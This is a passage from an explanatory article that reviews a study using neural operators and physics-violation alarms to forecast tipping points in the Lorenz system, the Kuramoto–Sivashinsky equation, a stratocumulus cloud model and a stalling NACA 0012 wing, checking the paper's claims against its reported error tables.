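This assumes that the calibration losses are independent draws from the same distribution as the losses of later pre-tipping forecasts, which is a hard condition to meet when the system drifts. The proposition also covers only false alarms, and doesn't give the probability that a real tipping point will set off the alarm.

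### Full, partial and approximate physics

The method can use any law that someone can evaluate on a predicted state. In the team's main tests, the laws ranged from complete equations to a single constraint.

| System | Law used for the physics loss | Does the check need the forcing? |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | All three equations | Yes |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | The whole equation | Yes |
| Clouds | Conservation of mass, one of five equations | Yes |
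| Wing | Air neither piles up nor vanishes | No |

When the complete equations are known, the check covers everything the network predicts. But researchers could then also solve those equations numerically, so the network's advantage is mainly speed.

Partial physics matters more in practice, because for many systems nobody has a complete and accurate set of equations. The cloud test used only this one:

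dz/dt = wₑ − D·z + wᵥ

Here z is the depth of the boundary layer, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, which the cloud caps. The layer deepens as air mixes in from above, at a rate wₑ, and thins as the air sinks, at a rate set by D. The term wᵥ adds mixing by taller cumulus clouds. Although the equation describes only the depth, wₑ depends on the layer's energy and wᵥ on the cloud fraction, so errors in energy or cloud fraction can also raise the loss.

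This equation holds exactly in the simulation because the team used it to generate their data. In the real atmosphere, mass is also conserved exactly, but the formulas for the mixing rates are empirical. A check on real clouds would therefore use physics that is approximate as well as incomplete.

The constraint for the wing is simpler still. At speeds too low to compress the air, as much air must leave any small region as enters it:

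∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0

where u and v are the horizontal and vertical velocities. The viscosity of the air and the angle of the wing do not appear, so the check needs no knowledge of the forcing. The price is that a great many wrong forecasts satisfy the equation, including a smooth flow that never stalls. The alarm can work only if the network's mistakes in unfamiliar conditions happen to create or destroy air, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

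Approximate physics means a law with slightly wrong constants. The team tested this on the Lorenz system by adding the same amount to all three constants in the physics check. With these constants, even a perfect forecast has a physics loss above zero. But the calibration forecasts go through the same check, so the threshold rises too, which offsets much of the error.

The threshold may not absorb all of the error in the physics check, and the direction of the error can matter. Suppose the earlier network, which predicts x will stay at −0.58, has an ordinary physics loss of at most 0.01 before tipping. With the exact law and a threshold of 0.01, the alarm places the event at p = 0.395. If the check uses a value of p that is always 0.05 too high, ordinary losses reach 0.06, the threshold rises to match, and the alarm still gives p = 0.395. If the value is always 0.05 too low, the threshold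 is again 0.06, but the loss falls before it rises because the violation at first cancels the built-in error. The alarm then places the event at p = 0.495. With p rising by 0.01 per unit of time, the real x would already have crossed zero on its way to the upper state, at a p of about 0.47.

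## Did it work on textbook equations of chaos?

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues tested the alarm on the Lorenz system and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, and it closely predicted when the tipping point would occur in both. They took the equations and the drifting forcing from Patel and Ott, whose reservoir computer, a simpler network, had already predicted both transitions with some error in the timing. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported similar successes by other groups on "archetypal" drifting systems. The new question was whether a forecaster could predict the timing of the transitions from violations of physics alone.

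### Two systems that lose their rhythm

The Lorenz system is a drastic simplification of convection, the churning of a fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ(t) − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

Here x describes the speed of the churning, and y and z describe temperature differences in the fluid. In Patel and Ott's version, σ is 10 and β is 8/3. The forcing is ρ, the strength of the heating, which drifts upwards at a growing rate:

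ρ(t) = 154 + 8 exp(t/100)

Each run starts at t = −600, with ρ barely above 154. By t = 0, ρ has risen to 162, and it reaches 166 at about t = 40.

The Lorenz system is famous for chaos, but its motion is periodic when the parameter ρ is between 154 and 166. The cycle shifts slightly as ρ drifts. Near 166, this stable cycle merges with an unstable one and both vanish, much as the two equilibria do in the cubic equation. The motion then becomes chaotic and spreads into states the system had not visited before.

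The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation describes a pattern of waves, u, around a ring:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x + ∂²u/∂x² + κ(t) ∂⁴u/∂x⁴ = 0

The last term damps fine ripples, and its coefficient is the forcing:

κ(t) = 0.0753 + 0.0034 exp(t/75.3)

Regular waves travel around the ring in one direction or the other until κ passes a threshold near 0.08, above which the pattern becomes chaotic. κ reaches 0.08 when exp(t/75.3) = 0.0047/0.0034, at about t = 24. But in Patel and Ott's noise-free runs, the waves turned chaotic only near t = 40, when κ was about 0.081. The waves may have lagged behind the drift in κ, or the exact threshold may be slightly above 0.08. κ would cross a threshold of 0.0805 at t = 32.

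Both transitions are abrupt, but neither has hysteresis, the feature that makes many climate tipping points hard to undo. Times are in the equations' own units, which the team call seconds.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The team generated 15 runs of the Lorenz system, trained on ten, and divided the other five between calibration and testing. Each step is 0.32 seconds. The RNN results below are from the version trained on eight steps, and errors are relative, as before.

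| Steps ahead | RNO | MNO | RNN | MNO error ÷ RNO error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0053 | 0.0156 | 0.0141 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.0033 | 0.0242 | 0.0139 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 0.0027 | 0.0311 | 0.0173 | 11.5 |
| 8 | 0.0028 | 0.0579 | 0.0150 | 20.7 |
| 16 | 0.0068 | 0.1035 | 0.0332 | 15.2 |
| 32 | 0.0434 | 0.1638 | 0.1096 | 3.8 |
| 64 | 0.1549 | 0.2274 | 0.2366 | 1.5 |
| 128 | 0.2585 | 0.3114 | 0.3434 | 1.2 |

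The RNO is the most accurate at every forecast distance. The team writes that it is at least ten times as accurate as the MNO for forecasts of up to 32 steps, but their figures support that only at 4, 8 and 16 steps. It is about three times as accurate at one step and four times at 32.

The RNN is also a stronger baseline here than the MNO. It has lower error up to 32 steps, and the version trained on 12 steps is slightly better than the MNO at 64 and 128. The RNO's lead over the RNN in the table is never more than about sixfold. With only three variables and no spatial pattern, a running memory seems to help more than the ability to work on functions.

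The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation has a spatial pattern. The team generated 200 runs and used 160 for training, 30 for calibration and 10 for testing. Each step lasts 1.6 seconds.

| Steps ahead | RNO | MNO | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0050 | 0.0525 |
| 4 | 0.0031 | 0.0150 | 0.1443 |
| 8 | 0.0419 | 0.2901 | 0.5488 |
| 12 | 0.1410 | 1.0751 | 0.9031 |
| 16 | 0.2919 | 1.2626 | 1.0031 |
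| 20 | 0.4008 | 1.3772 | 1.1561 |

The RNN's error is now much larger than either neural operator's from the start. The team report that the RNO improves on the MNO by 70.9% at 20 steps, which matches these figures. But at 20 steps the MNO does worse than a forecast of zero everywhere, which would have a relative error of exactly 1. The comparison at eight steps is more useful because the MNO still has some skill there. Its error at that point is seven times the RNO's.

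The RNO's error is lower than the others', but it grows about 14-fold between steps 4 and 8, although the team describe it as stable beyond the five steps used in training. Chaos explains little of this growth, so most of it must come from the network's own mistakes. According to Patel and Ott, small differences grow at a rate of about 0.043 per unit of time when κ is held fixed at 0.0816. At that rate, an error would grow by about a third over four steps and take 16 seconds to double.

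### The two warnings

The RNO predicted the Lorenz system's tipping point almost exactly, with a horizon of 64 seconds and a false-alarm level of about 3%.

This warning came well before the threshold. If the system tipped when ρ reached 166, the warning came at about t = −24, when ρ was 160. Patel and Ott's runs had all become chaotic by t = 60, and even if the system tipped that late, the warning would have come at t = −4, when ρ was still below 162.

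The alarm can be this accurate even though the RNO's error is already 0.26 at 128 steps and the forecast runs to 200, because it doesn't require an exact prediction of the system's state. A forecast that follows the right cycle slightly late can be far from the true state at every moment and still satisfy the equations almost perfectly. The physics loss stays low as long as the predicted motion obeys the equations, so it can remain useful after the forecast no longer matches the true state.

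For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the networks forecast ten steps, or 16 seconds, ahead. With a false-alarm level of 7%, the RNO again predicted the tipping point almost exactly, and it came closer than the MNO at every level the team showed. Both networks found the tipping point when forecasting only one or two steps ahead. At ten steps, the MNO's physics loss fluctuated even before the transition, which the team attribute to the MNO modelling the dynamics less accurately. These fluctuations raise its threshold and can hide a real warning.

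The team left the RNN out of this comparison because, they said, its forecast errors were ten times as large as those of the other two networks. The RNN's error is roughly ten times the MNO's at one and four steps, but less than twice the MNO's at eight steps and smaller than the MNO's at 12. The table therefore gives no good reason to assume that the RNN would have produced worse warnings than the MNO at a horizon of ten steps.

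The 16-second lead was probably measured to the visible change in the system's behaviour, which the team identify from its kinetic energy, and not to the earlier moment when κ crosses the threshold of 0.08. Each run starts at t = 0 and the warm-up takes 8 seconds, so the first 16-second forecast ends at t = 24, just as κ reaches that threshold. If the system tipped then, the team would have had almost no pre-tipping forecasts of that length for calibration. If the visible change came near t = 40, as in Patel and Ott's runs, the alarm went off at about t = 24 and gave little or no warning of the threshold itself. Anyone hoping to halt the drift before the threshold would have needed a longer forecast horizon.

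After the transition, the RNO's physics loss fell again, so a forecaster who started monitoring later might miss the peak. If chaotic waves had triggered the alarm only because they were new to the network, the loss should have stayed high for as long as the chaos lasted. The change from one kind of motion to the other therefore seems to have been harder for the network than the chaos that followed.

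### Checking against the wrong equations

When the team added the same number, η, to the parameters σ, ρ and β in the Lorenz physics check, the tipping point forecast 64 seconds ahead was still within one second of the real one.

Adding an η of 1 to all three constants would raise β by 38%, σ by 10% and ρ by less than 1%. But someone who predicted the tipping point simply by waiting for ρ to reach 166 would expect it almost nine seconds early if their assumed ρ were 1 too high.

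The alarm avoids this because it never uses the number 166. Adding η to β, for example, changes the expected rate of change of z by ηz, but calibration raises the threshold to allow for this. The team found that the loss still rose visibly above this higher background at the transition.

The result supports using equations whose constants are off by a small, fixed amount. It doesn't cover equations with a missing term, or ones whose error grows as the forcing drifts. A growing error could push the losses after calibration above the threshold without any tipping point, causing a false alarm.

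### How hard were these tests?

The Lorenz result is good evidence that the basic mechanism can work over a long horizon, because the network's predictions followed the system's laws closely enough through 200 steps for a violation at the transition to stand out. The result is much weaker evidence about systems that people observe only once and only partly understand.

The ten Lorenz training runs provided plenty of data. They contain about 6,400 seconds of motion before ρ reaches 166, which is 100 times the length of the forecast and enough for 20,000 separate steps. The equations were also known exactly, including how the forcing would change, and they contained no noise. In Patel and Ott's noisy version of the Lorenz system, irregular bursts appeared before the tipping point, and an alarm would have to distinguish them from the transition itself.

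A less obvious advantage is that the forcing followed the same course in every run. Only the starting state differed, and the team discarded the first part of each simulation to let the system settle into its cycle. A Lorenz test run is therefore much like a training run at a different point in the cycle. The Lorenz forecasts also cover very little variety, because there were at most four test runs.

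This design makes it difficult to tell what set off the alarm. If the training data continue right up to the tipping point, a network that fails there may be reacting to the transition or merely to forcing outside its training range. The loss fell after the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky transition even as κ moved further from its training range, which favours the first explanation. A direct test would end the training data well before the threshold. An alarm that responds to tipping should still give the date of the transition, while one that responds to unfamiliar forcing should go off soon after the training range ends.

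## Did it foresee the loss of low clouds in a simple climate model?

The cloud test had an error of 11 days at a horizon of 2.45 years. It resembles the climate more closely than the Lorenz and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky tests do. The transition has hysteresis, and random noise disturbs the forcing. But the model is drastically simplified, and climate scientists still disagree about whether real clouds would break up this way.

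### Clouds that cool from the top

Stratocumulus clouds form low, wide sheets, called decks, over cool seas. CliMA, a climate-modelling group led by Tapio Schneider, describes in its *FAQ* (2019) nearly unbroken decks that cover thousands of square kilometres off California, Peru and Namibia, with tops usually below 2 km. Stratocumulus decks cover about a fifth of the tropical ocean.

These decks reflect a lot of sunlight but trap little heat. How much heat a cloud radiates to space depends on the temperature of its top. The top of a low cloud is almost as warm as the sea below, so almost as much heat escapes as would from open water. Singer (2024), in *The role of small-scale cloud, aerosol, and radiation processes for Earth's climate*, estimates the resulting cooling at about 8°C, averaged over the globe.

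Unlike most low clouds, which form in air that rises from a warm surface, a stratocumulus deck depends on air that sinks from its top. The cloud top radiates infrared upwards and the dry air above sends back much less, so the top cools. The chilled air sinks and stirs the layer down to the sea, and this mixing carries moisture from the sea up to the cloud.

Carbon dioxide weakens this circulation. When there is more of it above the cloud, more infrared comes back down and the cloud top cools less. If the sinking air no longer reaches the surface, the cloud loses its moisture supply, which meteorologists call decoupling. A single ratio measures how close a deck is to this point:

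D = (evaporation ÷ cloud-top cooling) × (cloud thickness ÷ height of cloud top)

Evaporation here means the heat that water vapour carries up from the sea and releases when it condenses in the cloud. This heat makes the cloud layer more stable and harder for sinking air to cross. In Singer's model, a cloud deck stays connected to the sea when D is well below 1 and disconnects when D is above 1.

Two feedbacks speed up the loss. As the cloud thins, more sunlight reaches the sea and warms it, so evaporation increases. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas that further weakens the cooling at the cloud top.

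### The 2019 simulations

Tan, Schneider and colleagues (2017), in *Large-eddy simulation of subtropical cloud-topped boundary layers*, had found that stratocumulus breaks up in a warm enough climate as cloud-top cooling weakens. In 2019 Schneider, Colleen Kaul and Kyle Pressel reported that the break-up could be sudden and hard to reverse. They simulated a small patch of subtropical ocean using large-eddy simulation, which computes the larger swirls of turbulence directly. Unlike most earlier simulations of this kind, theirs let the sea surface warm in response to the clouds.

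The deck survived at 1,200 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide and broke up into scattered clouds at 1,300. Their figures give the following values of D:

| Carbon dioxide | Evaporation (W/m²) | Cloud-top cooling (W/m²) | Cloud thickness ÷ top height | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ppm | 107 | 74 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 1,200 ppm | 121 | 62 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 1,300 ppm | 209 | 5 | 0.49 | 20 |

Tripling the carbon dioxide raised D by about two-thirds, and the next 100 ppm raised it almost thirtyfold. The subtropical sea surface warmed by 10°C across the transition. The researchers estimated that losing the clouds would warm the globe by about 8°C, on top of the warming from carbon dioxide itself.

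A short calculation supports the global figure. These decks cover about 6.5% of the Earth, and replacing them with scattered cloud would increase the sunlight absorbed there by about 100 watts per square metre, or 6.5 averaged over the globe. The team multiplied this by 1.2°C of warming per watt, a value typical of the more sensitive climate models, so the warming would be smaller in a less sensitive climate.

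When the team lowered the carbon dioxide again, the deck re-formed only below 300 ppm, close to the pre-industrial level. Both states were possible between about 300 and 1,200 ppm, according to a summary by Salazar and Tziperman (2023). In a follow-up that isolated the effect of carbon dioxide on infrared radiation, the clouds broke up at 1,700 ppm, according to *Simulations show radiation changes cause sea-covering clouds to break up* (2020).

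### Five equations for a cloud deck

Singer and Schneider then reduced this behaviour to a model with five variables, which the Caltech-led team used for its test. Carbon dioxide is the model's only outside influence.

| Variable | What the equation expresses | What changes the variable |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the cloud-topped layer | Conservation of mass | Mixing with air from above; sinking air |
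| Energy of the air | Conservation of energy | Heat from the sea; warm air from above; cloud-top cooling; export to other regions |
| Total water in the air | Conservation of water | Evaporation; dry air from above; export to other regions |
| Cloud fraction | An empirical rule | Relaxation towards a value set by D |
| Sea surface temperature | The energy budget of a thin layer of ocean | Sunlight; infrared; evaporation; direct heating of the air; heat exchange with the rest of the ocean |

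Singer and Schneider chose the shape of the fourth equation, which is not a conservation law, so that cloud cover falls steeply as D approaches 1. With Singer's settings, the target cover is 96% at D = 0.35, 64% at D = 0.7 and 28% at D = 1. Cloud-top cooling in the model is proportional to cloud cover, so losing some cloud weakens the cooling, which raises D and removes more cloud.

The cloud deck in this model survives at 1,200 ppm of carbon dioxide, breaks up at about 1,300 and returns only at 400. Singer and Schneider tuned three of the model's constants to match the 2019 simulations. They also gave extra weight to the simulations at the two ends of the carbon dioxide range to preserve the model's hysteresis, even if that made it less accurate in between. The model helps to explain the simulated break-up, but because it was tuned to the simulations, its agreement with them is not independent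 evidence that real clouds would behave this way.

### The test

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues generated 150 runs of 20 years each and used 45 for training, 100 for calibration and five for testing. Carbon dioxide started at 400 ppm and rose by 10% a year, with added noise:

CO₂(t) = 400 × 1.1ᵗ + 2.5 W(t)

Here t is the time in years and W is a random walk. Without the noise, the level would be about 1,040 ppm after 10 years and 2,690 ppm after 20. It would pass 1,300 ppm after about 12.4 years.

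This is far faster than in the real atmosphere, where carbon dioxide has recently risen by roughly 2 to 4 ppm a year, or less than 1%. ZME Science gives the level as 411 ppm in 2018, up from 280 in the mid-19th century. The simulated level rises by that much in its first three years. At a steady 3 ppm a year, going from 400 to 1,300 ppm would take 300 years.

The network made forecasts in 128-day intervals, up to 2.45 years ahead. The team report that other intervals on the order of 100 days would have worked about as well.

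The alarm missed the true date by 0.03 years both when the team checked only the conservation of mass, with a false-alarm level of 7%, and when it checked all five equations, with a level of 8%. For the full check, the team had to scale each equation by the size of its variable, because the variables differ by several orders of magnitude and the largest would otherwise have dominated the physics loss.

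The four extra equations therefore made no visible improvement. This is encouraging for systems whose physics is only partly known, but the mass equation is exact in this model and already depends on the energy and cloud fraction.

The 11-day figure comes from a single test run. The team does not report the average error over the five test runs or the spread between them, so readers can't tell from the published numbers whether 11 days is typical. The team also compared the three networks at a range of false-alarm levels, and the RNO gave the smallest dating error at most of them.

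### Three networks, nearly the same error

The January version of the paper says that the RNO outperforms the other networks "by orders of magnitude" on the cloud model. The errors in its own appendix contradict this:

| Steps ahead | RNO | MNO | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0234 | 0.0246 | 0.0285 |
| 2 | 0.0326 | 0.0342 | 0.0360 |
| 4 | 0.0449 | 0.0472 | 0.0481 |
| 8 | 0.0614 | 0.0647 | 0.0645 |
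| 16 | 0.0852 | 0.0860 | 0.0868 |

The RNO is the most accurate at every forecast length, but its error is only 5% lower than the MNO's at eight steps, about the length of the tipping-point forecast, and 1% lower at 16. It also needs about 25 times as much GPU memory.

The noise may explain why the three networks have such similar errors. Each time the forecast distance doubles, the RNO's error grows by a factor of about 1.4, roughly the square root of two. A random walk spreads at that rate, and the noise in the forcing is a random walk. If most of the error comes from future noise that no network could predict, all three are near the best possible score, and the test gives little evidence of which has best learned how the clouds behave.

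The model also lacks the chaos that made the networks perform differently in the earlier tests. It settles into a steady state when carbon dioxide is held fixed. A long memory should still help a network infer the drift in carbon dioxide, but the benefit is slight on these figures.

### How much do the 11 days mean?

An error of 11 days is small even for this model. If the cloud breaks up near 1,300 ppm, when carbon dioxide is rising by about 124 ppm a year, the error corresponds to less than 4 ppm. The warning would come at about 1,030 ppm, before the forcing reached the threshold.

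But the break-up dates probably varied little from run to run, because all the runs followed the same rising curve. After 12 years the noise has a standard deviation of about 9 ppm, which shifts the date of crossing 1,300 ppm by only about 26 days. Someone who knew the average break-up date from the other runs could usually have predicted the date to within about a month without any network.

As in the Lorenz test, conditions outside the training data, rather than the collapse, could have triggered the alarm. Ending the training data at 800 ppm, for example, would help separate the two explanations.

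The dates also depend on the model's ocean being just one metre deep. Singer and Schneider wanted to study the model's equilibrium states, which the depth does not affect, and a shallow ocean lets the sea surface adjust in about 50 days. Singer gives an adjustment time of about four years for a more realistic depth of 30 metres. With carbon dioxide rising by 10% a year, the deeper ocean would lag well behind the forcing, and the cloud would break up later. The 2.45-year lead and the 11-day error are therefore specific to the model's timescale.

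The CO2 level at which the cloud breaks up is far less certain than the date of the simulated event. In Singer's model, a 7% increase in the constant that controls how readily heat and moisture pass from sea to air lowers the threshold from 1,900 to 750 ppm.

### Would the Earth's clouds do this?

The basic mechanism has wide support. Cloud-top cooling sustains these decks, and greenhouse gases weaken that cooling. It is much less clear whether this could cause a tipping point in the Earth's climate. When the 2019 study appeared, Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at MIT, called the mechanism "a plausible, but not yet proven, route" to one, as the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2019) reported.

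Researchers disagree about what makes the break-up abrupt. Schneider, Kaul and Pressel considered the warming of the sea surface crucial, and results from Singer's model support this. When she held the sea surface temperature and the strength of the warm layer above the cloud fixed, the cloud deck survived even at 8,000 ppm. When she stopped the radiation from responding to extra water vapour, the deck did not break up until 2,800 ppm.

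Salazar and Tziperman independently built a similar model and got a different result. In their preprint, *Exploring subtropical stratocumulus multiple equilibria using a mixed-layer model* (2022), the cloud still broke up abruptly when they switched off both feedbacks. They caution that their model is simple and that the feedbacks may matter under present-day conditions. Their result suggests the abruptness depends less on one set of assumptions, but it also means the two models lose their clouds for partly different reasons.

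The effect of the wider circulation is even less settled. Air sinks slowly over the subtropical oceans and holds the cloud layer down, and in climate models this sinking weakens as the world warms. In the 2019 simulations, weaker sinking raised the carbon dioxide threshold for losing the clouds. The threshold rose to about 1,400 ppm when the sinking weakened by 1% for each degree of tropical warming, and to about 2,200 ppm when it weakened by 3%. The hysteresis also narrowed, and in the 3% case the cloud deck re-formed once carbon dioxide fell below 1,900 ppm.

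Datseris (2026), in *Interplay between decreasing subsidence and stratocumulus-cumulus transitions*, finds the opposite. In his model, weaker sinking lets the layer deepen, which speeds up the change from stratocumulus to scattered cumulus, and the transition is most sensitive to the circulation. Observations partly support this mechanism, since stratocumulus already gives way to scattered cloud farther from the coast, where the sinking is weaker. But the sea is also warmer there, so the pattern does not isolate the effect of the sinking. If Datseris is right, the 2019 team's adjustment for circulation moved the threshold in the wrong direction.

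A whole region may lose its low clouds gradually even if each patch has a sharp threshold. In Singer's model, a patch where the sea is at 288 K (about 15°C) under today's carbon dioxide keeps its cloud deck until carbon dioxide reaches 2,350 ppm, while one at 294 K has already lost it at 400 ppm. Across the north-east Pacific, she expects the deck to retreat towards the cold water near the coast, making the regional change "smooth, not sharp". Seasons and weather would smooth it further. Such a loss could still warm the planet a great deal, but it would give much less signal to an alarm designed to detect sudden failure.

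Global climate models represent these clouds poorly, which makes it hard to use them to settle the matter. The relevant turbulence is about 10 metres across, while a typical grid cell is about 100 kilometres wide. Schneider, Kaul and Pressel noted that global models run at up to 9,000 ppm of CO2 had shown no such instability, and they attributed this to the models' treatment of clouds. Schneider called this "a blind spot in climate modeling" in Caltech's *High CO2 Levels Can Destabilize Marine Layer Clouds*.

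The distant past offers indirect support. About 50 million years ago the Arctic was free of frost, and the global climate models of 2019 could reproduce this only with more than 4,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, although reconstructions put the level below 2,000. A loss of stratocumulus clouds would supply the missing warmth, but so would any other strong feedback that the models lacked.

In a first attempt to bring the mechanism into a global model, Singer replaced the model's low-cloud scheme in the subtropics with a rule based on D. At 1,140 ppm of carbon dioxide, four times the pre-industrial level, cloud cover fell by 15 to 20 percentage points at six sites in the south-east Pacific, and the cloud decks shrank towards the continents. The planet warmed by about 11°C, close to the 12°C in the standard version of the model, so there was no sign of an extra jump of 8°C. But 1,140 ppm is just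 below the 2019 threshold, and Singer calls the results preliminary. She planned more runs at eight times the pre-industrial level, and others that lower carbon dioxide again to look for hysteresis.

Schneider, Kaul and Pressel wrote that high emissions could bring greenhouse gases to the equivalent of 1,300 ppm of carbon dioxide within a century. Singer's thesis describes such extreme concentrations as "not relevant for 21st century climate change". Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026) reports that clouds remain a main reason forecasts of future warming differ. Datseris argues that climate scientists should routinely study unlikely outcomes that would have very large effects, such as this one.

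## Did it foresee the stall of a simulated wing?

The wing experiments were harder than the cloud test because the networks had to predict a whole velocity field instead of five variables, and the alarm relied on only a weak physical constraint, that air neither piles up nor vanishes. When the wing tilted slowly, all three networks often predicted the timing of the transitions correctly, and the RNO did best overall. The forecasts covered only a short time ahead, and when the wing tilted fast, all three networks predicted the stall later than it occurred.

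### Lift, stall and the wake

Lift is the part of the air's force on a wing that acts at right angles to the oncoming air. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and that air. At small angles, tilting the wing further increases lift because the air follows the upper surface and leaves the wing heading downwards. Beyond a critical angle, the air stops following the surface. Ricardo Vinuesa, who studies fluid dynamics and machine learning at KTH in Stockholm, describes it breaking away and leaving a bubble of swirling air. The wing then stalls, meaning that its lift falls as the angle increases.

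The air behind a wing, its wake, can become unsteady well before that. Vortices peel off the wing and drift downstream, and each one pushes the lift slightly up or down. At a certain angle, the vortices start to leave in pairs instead of singly. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues call this the wake transition and treat it as a separate tipping point.

The angles at which these changes happen depend on the Reynolds number:

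Re = U · C / ν

U is the speed of the air, C is the chord (the distance from the wing's front edge to its back edge) and ν is the air's viscosity divided by its density. Near the ground, ν is about 0.000015 square metres per second. A wing with a 10-centimetre chord therefore has a Reynolds number of 5,000 at 0.75 metres per second, which is slower than walking pace.

### The simulations

The team used the NACA 0012, a standard symmetrical wing section whose greatest thickness is 12% of its chord. They simulated two-dimensional flow around it on a mesh of about 200,000 cells. They did ten runs at a Reynolds number of 1,000 and ten at 5,000, each from a different starting state. The wing stayed level while the incoming air changed direction, which raised the angle of attack by 0.33 degrees per time unit. One time unit is how long the air takes to travel one chord, or about 0.13 seconds for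 the 10-centimetre wing.

The team identified the true tipping points by inspecting the lift coefficient by eye. The coefficient is the lift divided by ½ρU² times the wing's area, where ρ is the air's density and U is the speed of the oncoming air. The networks predict only the air's velocity, and the alarm uses only that velocity, so the lift curve is a separate record of when each event happened.

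The team had some choice in which changes to count as tipping points. At a Reynolds number of 1,000 it marked only the stall, while at 5,000 the wake transition comes before the stall. *Fluid flow around NACA 0012 airfoil at low-Reynolds numbers* (2020) reports that at 1,000 the flow is steady below about 8 degrees and sheds vortices above that angle. The onset of shedding is also a change in kind, but the team treated it as part of the ordinary behaviour before the stall.

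The networks advance 0.1 time units per step, and the alarm relies on a forecast ten steps ahead, or one time unit. The wing tilts by 0.33 degrees in that time. Tilting from level to a stall at about 15 degrees takes some 45 time units, so the warning covers roughly the last 2% of the tilt.

The alarm's forecast of one time unit would also be shorter than one cycle of vortex shedding. Sudarsana, Singh and Sareen (2025), in *Wake Stabilization and Force Modulation via Surface Dimples on an Airfoil*, simulated the same section at 10 degrees and a Reynolds number of 1,000. Their wing shed vortices at 0.875 cycles per time unit, or one cycle every 1.14 units. The shedding makes lift rise and fall. This also makes the true date harder to pin down, because anyone reading the lift curve has to distinguish a lasting drop from these swings.

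### Forecasts of the next transition

In the three basic tests, the team trained each network on the flow before an event and used it to forecast that event. At a Reynolds number of 1,000, the RNO predicted the time of the stall most accurately at every false-alarm level shown. Its physics loss was the steadiest before the stall, which made abnormal values easier to spot. For the two transitions at 5,000, it did at least as well as the MNO and the RNN, which were often accurate too. The team shows these timing errors only in graphs and gives no number to compare with the 11 days for the clouds.

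At 5,000, the physics loss of both the RNO and the MNO rose slightly around the wake transition and more around the stall. This means the networks' errors in unfamiliar flow created or destroyed air, which must happen for the alarm to work. The RNN's loss was noisy throughout, especially near the stall.

Some of the rise could come from how the team measured the violation. They sampled the flow at points 0.01 chords apart and estimated the gain or loss of air from the differences in velocity between neighbouring points. These estimates are least accurate where the velocity changes sharply, so strong vortices can produce a small apparent violation even in a perfect forecast. Applying the same check to the simulated flow itself would show the size of this effect.

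The networks' errors in predicting the velocity tell a less favourable story about the RNO. These are relative errors at a Reynolds number of 5,000:

| Test data | Steps ahead | RNO | MNO | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the wake transition | 5 | 0.0180 | 0.0173 | 0.0166 |
| Before the wake transition | 10 | 0.0294 | 0.0291 | 0.0269 |
| Before the wake transition | 25 | 0.0631 | 0.0611 | 0.0621 |
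| Before the stall | 2 | 0.0070 | 0.0105 | 0.1314 |
| Before the stall | 4 | 0.0165 | 0.0118 | 0.1341 |
| Before the stall | 8 | 0.0413 | 0.0146 | 0.1371 |

Before the wake transition, the three networks perform almost equally well, with the RNO slightly the worst. One likely reason is that memory helps little here. In the cloud test the carbon dioxide level was hidden from the networks, but here a single snapshot of the velocity gives a good idea of the angle of attack, because the air some distance from the wing flows in nearly the same direction as the incoming air.

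On the data leading up to the stall, the RNO is more accurate than the MNO at two steps but less accurate at four, just beyond the three steps used in training. By eight steps, the RNO's error is 2.8 times the MNO's. The team had expected this to be the hardest of the three settings because the network has to learn the flow on both sides of the wake transition. The RNN performs poorly here, and its error hardly changes between two steps and eight, as one would expect if it reproduced the average flow and missed the vortices.

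The alarm uses forecasts ten steps ahead. The MNO probably predicts the flow better at that range, but the team report that the RNO was generally better at forecasting the tipping points. As in the Lorenz test, a forecast can have a large error and still satisfy the physical law, for instance if a vortex is slightly out of place. A network that kept predicting accurately beyond the stall would also give a weaker alarm.

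### Beyond the training data

In the Lorenz and cloud tests, it was hard to tell whether the alarm was triggered by tipping or just by forcing outside the training range. One of the wing tests comes closer to separating the two. The team trained three networks on the flow at a Reynolds number of 5,000 up to the wake transition, then used them to forecast the later stall. With a false-alarm level of 11%, all three forecast the stall mostly correctly.

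The team describe a small rise in the loss near the wake transition and a larger one near the stall, even for networks trained only on the earlier flow. If unfamiliar angles alone had driven the alarm, the loss should have climbed steadily once the wing passed the end of the training range. The two rises are therefore the best evidence in the wing tests that the alarm responds to the transitions themselves.

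Because the loss rises twice, a low threshold would date the wake transition instead of the stall. To date the stall, the threshold has to lie above the first rise and below the second. To set it there, the forecaster needs calibration data from between the two events or must already know that a bigger one is coming.

In the other two transfer tests, the team trained networks on pre-stall flow at a Reynolds number of 1,000 and used them to forecast both transitions at 5,000, including a wake transition that never occurs in the training runs. The RNO did much better than the MNO and the RNN on both events. At a false-alarm level of 11%, the RNN gave no warning of the wake transition.

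Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues conclude that how well the method generalises depends on how accurately the network has learned the dynamics. Their error figures don't fully support this. On the flow at 1,000, the RNO's error was only 1% to 18% lower than the MNO's, depending on forecast length, and at ten steps the two were almost equal (0.0215 and 0.0220). Accuracy on familiar flow was therefore a poor guide to the large gap on unfamiliar flow. The RNO's warm-up on the new flow may have helped, since the MNO receives only the latest interval.

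The three basic tests gave little reason to choose the RNO over the MNO, which needs less computation. Forecasters who expect conditions to leave the training range have a better reason to choose the RNO, but the evidence comes from one wing section, one tilt rate and a fivefold change in Reynolds number. Larger changes could be much harder to forecast. Sudarsana and colleagues found that a row of dimples reduced the fluctuations in lift by 26.5% at a Reynolds number of 5,300, but increased the fluctuations in force about sevenfold at 10,000.

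### Tilting the wing faster

The team repeated the stall test at an unspecified Reynolds number, with the wing tilting at rates of 1.32 and 5 degrees per time unit. At the slower rate, which was four times the original, all three networks forecast the stall accurately.

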